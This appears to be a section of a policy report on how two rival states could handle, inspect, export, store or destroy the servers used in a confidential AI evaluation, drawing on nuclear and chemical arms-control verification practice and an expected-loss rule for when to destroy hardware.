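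The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives custody of the permanent inspection equipment to an international body, the Technical Secretariat of the treaty's organization (CTBTO), which also certifies and seals it. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force. An inspected state may check the equipment on arrival and exclude anything that lacks approval or certification. After that, it protects its secrets mainly by controlling what inspectors take away. It may examine all measurements and photographs, retain pictures of sensitive places unrelated to the inspection, and put photographs under joint seal on its own territory. Rules published by the CTBTO also require inspectors to analyze samples on site whenever possible and let the inspected state ask for unused portions back.

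A similar secretariat could own the servers for confidential AI tests and move them from one test to the next, so neither rival would take the machines home. But the secretariat's warehouse would fill with hardware that had held several countries' models, and its staff would come from countries with an interest in those models.

Chemical weapons inspectors have a simpler rule for very sensitive documents. The confidentiality policy of the OPCW (2019), which carries out the inspections, allows material such as process diagrams and on-site sample data to stay at the inspected plant, where inspectors can use it during their visit but don't take it away. They are not allowed to record sensitive information that has no bearing on compliance. Two states could apply the first rule to hardware, so that nothing that has held weights or test items leaves the site intact.

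The UK government, in describing its research on arms control verification, asks for inspection equipment that both sides have approved and that is "incapable of acquiring sensitive information". A simple sensor may be able to meet that standard, but an AI server can't, because it has to load both states' secrets to do its work. The problem was easier in that respect under all these treaties, so they are more useful as models for custody, inventories and access than for dealing with data left on the hardware.

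### One unit for use and its twin for inspection

Inspectors who verify nuclear warheads face a problem much like that of the two states. They need to trust a detector that the host will not let them examine after it has measured a secret object. *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, suggests examining an identical detector instead.

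MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, set out a fuller procedure:

1. Both states design the measuring system together.
2. The host checks several identical copies and satisfies itself that none of them will leak its secrets.
3. The inspectors choose one copy at random for the measurement and at least one other to take home. Any remaining copies stay under joint seal as spares.
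4. The inspectors examine their copy in their own laboratory, for as long as they like.
5. Both sides test the copy chosen for use, and then measure the warhead with it.

The inspectors don't need access to the used copy after the test, so the host can keep it. The host doesn't know in advance which copy the inspectors will examine. If it alters one copy in ten, there is a 10% chance that the altered copy is used in the test and a 10% chance that it goes to the inspectors' laboratory. Altering more copies would raise the chance of exposure as much as the chance of success.

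The odds are worse for the inspecting state when a test uses several machines and one altered machine is enough to compromise it. Suppose the states buy five servers, use four and take one apart. A single altered server has an 80% chance of being used and a 20% chance of being taken apart. If they bought two large servers and ran the test on one, the odds would be even. This is another reason to use as few machines as possible.

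Taking apart an unused twin of the machine can reveal a hidden chip or a departure from the agreed design. It can't show what the used machine still contains, because the twin has never held secret data. The method mainly lets the two states divide custody more cleanly, with one keeping the used machines and the other getting an unused one to take apart.

MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection doesn't solve the problem of trust, because both units have to stay unchanged afterward. An inspecting state will find this hard to guarantee for a large machine in a building that the host controls, far from the border. They recommend choosing among small modules, which are cheaper to duplicate and easier to transport, though people can lose track of modules that are too small. A single accelerator board would be a convenient size. In the later paper, MacArthur and colleagues add that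 the method can become cumbersome and expensive, and that how it would work in practice is not well understood. They also require that the system store no secret information when its power is off. An AI server nearly meets that condition if it has been stripped, but not if its drives are still inside.

The United Kingdom and Norway have some practical experience with random selection. Mykkeltveit (2012), in *Semiannual Technical Summary*, describes their joint exercises, in which officials from two imaginary countries verified the dismantling of an imaginary bomb containing a cobalt source. In June 2009 they tested an information barrier, a device that takes a radiation measurement and shows only whether the object passed. It worked all four times. But the host country supplied all the equipment used in the secure area, and the inspectors did not check that it was genuine during the exercise.

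In the 2010 exercise, the inspectors randomly picked two sets of seals for a container from the host's supply. They took one set away and destroyed it in analysis, and the host's staff applied the other to the container, where it stayed. Mykkeltveit judges the selection a success, but both sides lost sight of the seals at times between choosing and applying them. These were friendly countries handling a plastic bag of seals in a short exercise, so two rivals should expect trouble keeping track of 32 accelerators over several weeks.

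*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes another way to divide the work, in which the host supplies the hardware that handles secret measurements and the inspecting state supplies the firmware that runs on it. In an AI test, the state keeping the machines could likewise be the one to supply them, so its rival would leave behind nothing it needed back.

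### What owners may do with the accelerators

An owner can generally sell or scrap its machines, but it may need an export license to take them home. Whether it does depends on the item, its destination and its user, and buying the item does not remove the requirement. American rules can also apply to American hardware abroad, so moving it from one foreign country to another may require the US government's permission.

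The details of export controls change quickly. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the United States was controlling exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department began to consider licenses for exporting some accelerators to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. The rules can change again after the parties sign an agreement and before the test ends, so the parties have to check the ones in force on the day of shipment.

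If the test takes place in the United States, a Chinese test owner could pay for the servers and still have no right to ship them home. For a test in China, the parties might need a license to bring the accelerators in. Twin selection has the same problem, because sending an untouched accelerator to a rival's laboratory is an export even if the laboratory plans to dissect it. One board adds almost nothing to a country's computing power, so the two governments could reasonably agree on an exception. They could also let the inspectors do the dissection at the test site or in a third country.

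A future treaty might also limit custody. Under the 16-H100 limit in the draft treaty discussed earlier, a state that took home all 32 accelerators from the example would have to put them in a monitored facility or give up half.

The parties can avoid most of this uncertainty by applying for every license before the test begins. They also need a fallback, such as destroying the hardware if a license has not arrived within 60 days. Without a fallback, the machines stay where they are if a license is refused, and the host becomes their custodian without anyone's agreement.

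### A rule for when to destroy

Suppose a custodian has a probability *p* of recovering a secret from the hardware, the secret's owner would then suffer a loss *L*, and the hardware is worth *V*. On average, destruction pays when

*p* × *L* > *V*.

Dividing by *L* gives the threshold: the states should destroy the hardware if *p* is greater than *V*/*L*.

In this example, *V* is $2 million. At the $30,000 apiece assumed earlier, the 32 accelerators cost $960,000, and the rest would have to cover the servers, memory, network equipment and spares. These figures are illustrative, not market quotes. The price of used accelerators can change a lot within months, so the states should ask for offers on the actual machines when the test ends. *V* may turn out lower than they hoped, which would make destruction easier to justify. Some of the machines' chips are missing, the manufacturer may have revoked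 their certificates, and few buyers want a server that two rival governments could have tampered with.

If the loss of the weights would cost their owner $1 billion, the threshold is

$2 million ÷ $1 billion = 0.2%.

The weights owner should therefore want the hardware destroyed if it thinks a rival laboratory has more than a 1 in 500 chance of success.

The answer is very different for the test items. If replacing all 2,000 would cost $4 million, or $2,000 each, the threshold is a 50% chance of a leak. Below that, keeping the hardware and writing new questions after a leak is cheaper on average than destroying it.

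This assumes that the test owner finds out about the leak. If it doesn't, it may keep using questions that its rival has already seen, and pass a dangerous model because the developer trained it on the answers. The loss would then be much greater than $4 million. The test owner can protect itself by retiring the questions after every test, but retiring all of them costs $4 million, twice the value of the hardware. Retirement is cheaper than destroying the hardware only if fewer than 1,000 of the questions could otherwise have been used again. That seems quite possible, since a question loses some of its value as models improve and developers learn what examiners look for.

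The two thresholds also help decide who should keep the machines. A custodian can steal only what it doesn't already have. If the weights owner keeps the machines, the $4 million in test items is at risk and the threshold is 50%. If the test owner keeps them, the $1 billion in weights is at risk and the threshold is 0.2%. With these numbers, the weights owner should keep the hardware. The case for this is much weaker if the test items contain real knowledge about weapons, because losing them might then be as serious as losing the model.

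A vendor or a third country could look for both secrets, so the two expected losses have to be added:

*p*(weights) × $1 billion + *p*(items) × $4 million > $2 million.

With a 0.1% chance for the weights and a 10% chance for the items, the left side is $1.4 million, and keeping the hardware is slightly better. If the chance for the weights is 0.2% instead, the left side is $2.4 million, and the states should destroy the hardware.

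The same rule applies to single parts. If a drive costs $500 and might hold a readable copy of the weights, destroying it is worthwhile if the chance of someone recovering them is above one in 2 million. No erase command is reliable enough to justify keeping such a drive. Destroying and replacing all the non-volatile parts for $20,000 makes sense if it lowers the chance of losing the weights by at least one in 50,000. If one accelerator looks suspect in the X-ray images, the states can destroy that board for $30,000 and keep the other 31.

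### Disagreements about the odds

The rule's obvious weakness is that nobody knows *p*. No published experiment seems to give the odds of recovering a model or a set of questions from a properly wiped accelerator. A state can estimate *p* by multiplying, for example, the chance that a secret survived, the chance that a laboratory can read it, and the chance that the surviving piece is useful. If these are 5%, 10% and 10%, the product is 0.05%, well below the threshold for the weights. But each number is a guess, and if all three are half their true values, *p* is 0.4%.

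Uncertainty about *p* tends to favor destruction. Suppose a state thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely. The average is about 0.5%, which gives an expected loss of $5 million for the weights. Almost all of that loss comes from the higher guess, so a state that wants to keep the hardware has to show that high values of *p* are very unlikely, not just that its best guess is low.

The two states will probably disagree about *p*, and the state that owns the hardware has a reason to understate it, while the state whose weights are inside has a reason to overstate it. The agreement could avoid this argument by letting either state buy the hardware at a price fixed before the test and have it destroyed. If the weights owner believes that *p* is 1%, it would pay $2 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million. If it believes that *p* is 0.1%, the expected loss is only $1 million, so it would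 not buy. The price has to be fixed beforehand because the seller could otherwise demand nearly $10 million from a worried buyer.

A government may also decide not to rely on expected loss alone. An insurer with thousands of policies can expect its losses to even out, but a state may hold only a few confidential tests. If *p* is 0.1%, the expected loss for the weights is $1 million, and the rule favors keeping the hardware. But an official who saved $2 million this way and lost the country's best model would have a hard time defending the decision. A cautious state can account for this by multiplying *L* by some factor. A factor of 10 lowers the threshold for the weights from 0.2% to 0.02%. The rule is therefore most convincing when it favors destruction, since a cautious government would agree. When it favors keeping the hardware, a government might still reasonably pay for destruction.

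### Storing the hardware until the secrets age

The states could also put the machines in storage and decide later. This helps if the secrets lose value faster than the hardware. Suppose the weights lose half their value every 6 months, as newer models overtake them, and the hardware loses half its value every 24 months. If *p* is 1%, the expected loss starts at $10 million and the hardware at $2 million. After *t* months they are equal when

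$10 million × 2^(−*t*/6) = $2 million × 2^(−*t*/24).

This simplifies to 2^(*t*/8) = 5, so *t* = 8 × log₂ 5, or about 19 months. By then the hardware is worth about $1.2 million, and so is the expected loss. The wait depends on *p*:

| Chance of recovery | Months until the balance tips | Value of the hardware then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0 | $2.0 million |
| 0.5% | 11 | $1.5 million |
| 1% | 19 | $1.2 million |
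| 5% | 37 | $0.7 million |
| 10% | 45 | $0.5 million |

However, if the states release the hardware as soon as the expected loss has fallen to the hardware's value, they are no better off than if they had destroyed everything on the first day. With *p* at 1%, the best time for release is after about 35 months. The hardware is then worth about $740,000 and the expected loss has fallen to about $180,000, so the states are roughly $550,000 better off than if they had destroyed everything at the start.

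Guarding the hardware could easily cost more than that. Posting one guard from each state around the clock takes 17,520 hours of work a year. At $30 an hour, that is about $530,000 a year, or $1.5 million over 35 months. Storage makes financial sense only where guards are on duty anyway, such as at a permanent test center.

Storage also gives thieves, or a government that changes its mind, more time to seize the hardware. In the third month, the weights would still be worth about $700 million. If the chance of a seizure is *s* per month, and whoever seizes the hardware has a 1% chance of recovering the weights, the expected loss over 35 months is about *s* × $85 million. A monthly seizure chance of 0.65%, or about 8% a year, would cancel the whole gain from storage.

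Seals may not last that long either. In the 2009 exercise, some of the seals began to peel off the painted walls within days. Mykkeltveit thinks such seals may be adequate for a short time but calls for new ideas for longer periods, because the host can use all the resources of a state to look for weaknesses. The two states could inspect and replace the seals every month, but every visit gives someone a chance to tamper with the hardware.

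The result depends heavily on the rates assumed. If AI progress halves the value of the weights every 3 months, the expected loss from a leak falls below the value of the hardware after 8 months, when the hardware is still worth $1.6 million. If laboratories get better at recovering data and *p* doubles every year, this takes 56 months, and the hardware is then worth $400,000. For a secret that keeps its value, such as a question that reveals how to make a weapon, waiting strengthens the case for destruction, because the hardware loses value while the possible loss stays the same. If destruction is justified for such a secret at all, the states should destroy the hardware at once.

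If the states choose storage, the agreement should set a date for release or destruction and let either state demand destruction earlier. It should also require that, if either state withdraws, the hardware be destroyed before the guards leave. Otherwise, one state would be alone with the crates once the agreement ended, when it had the least reason to respect the seals.
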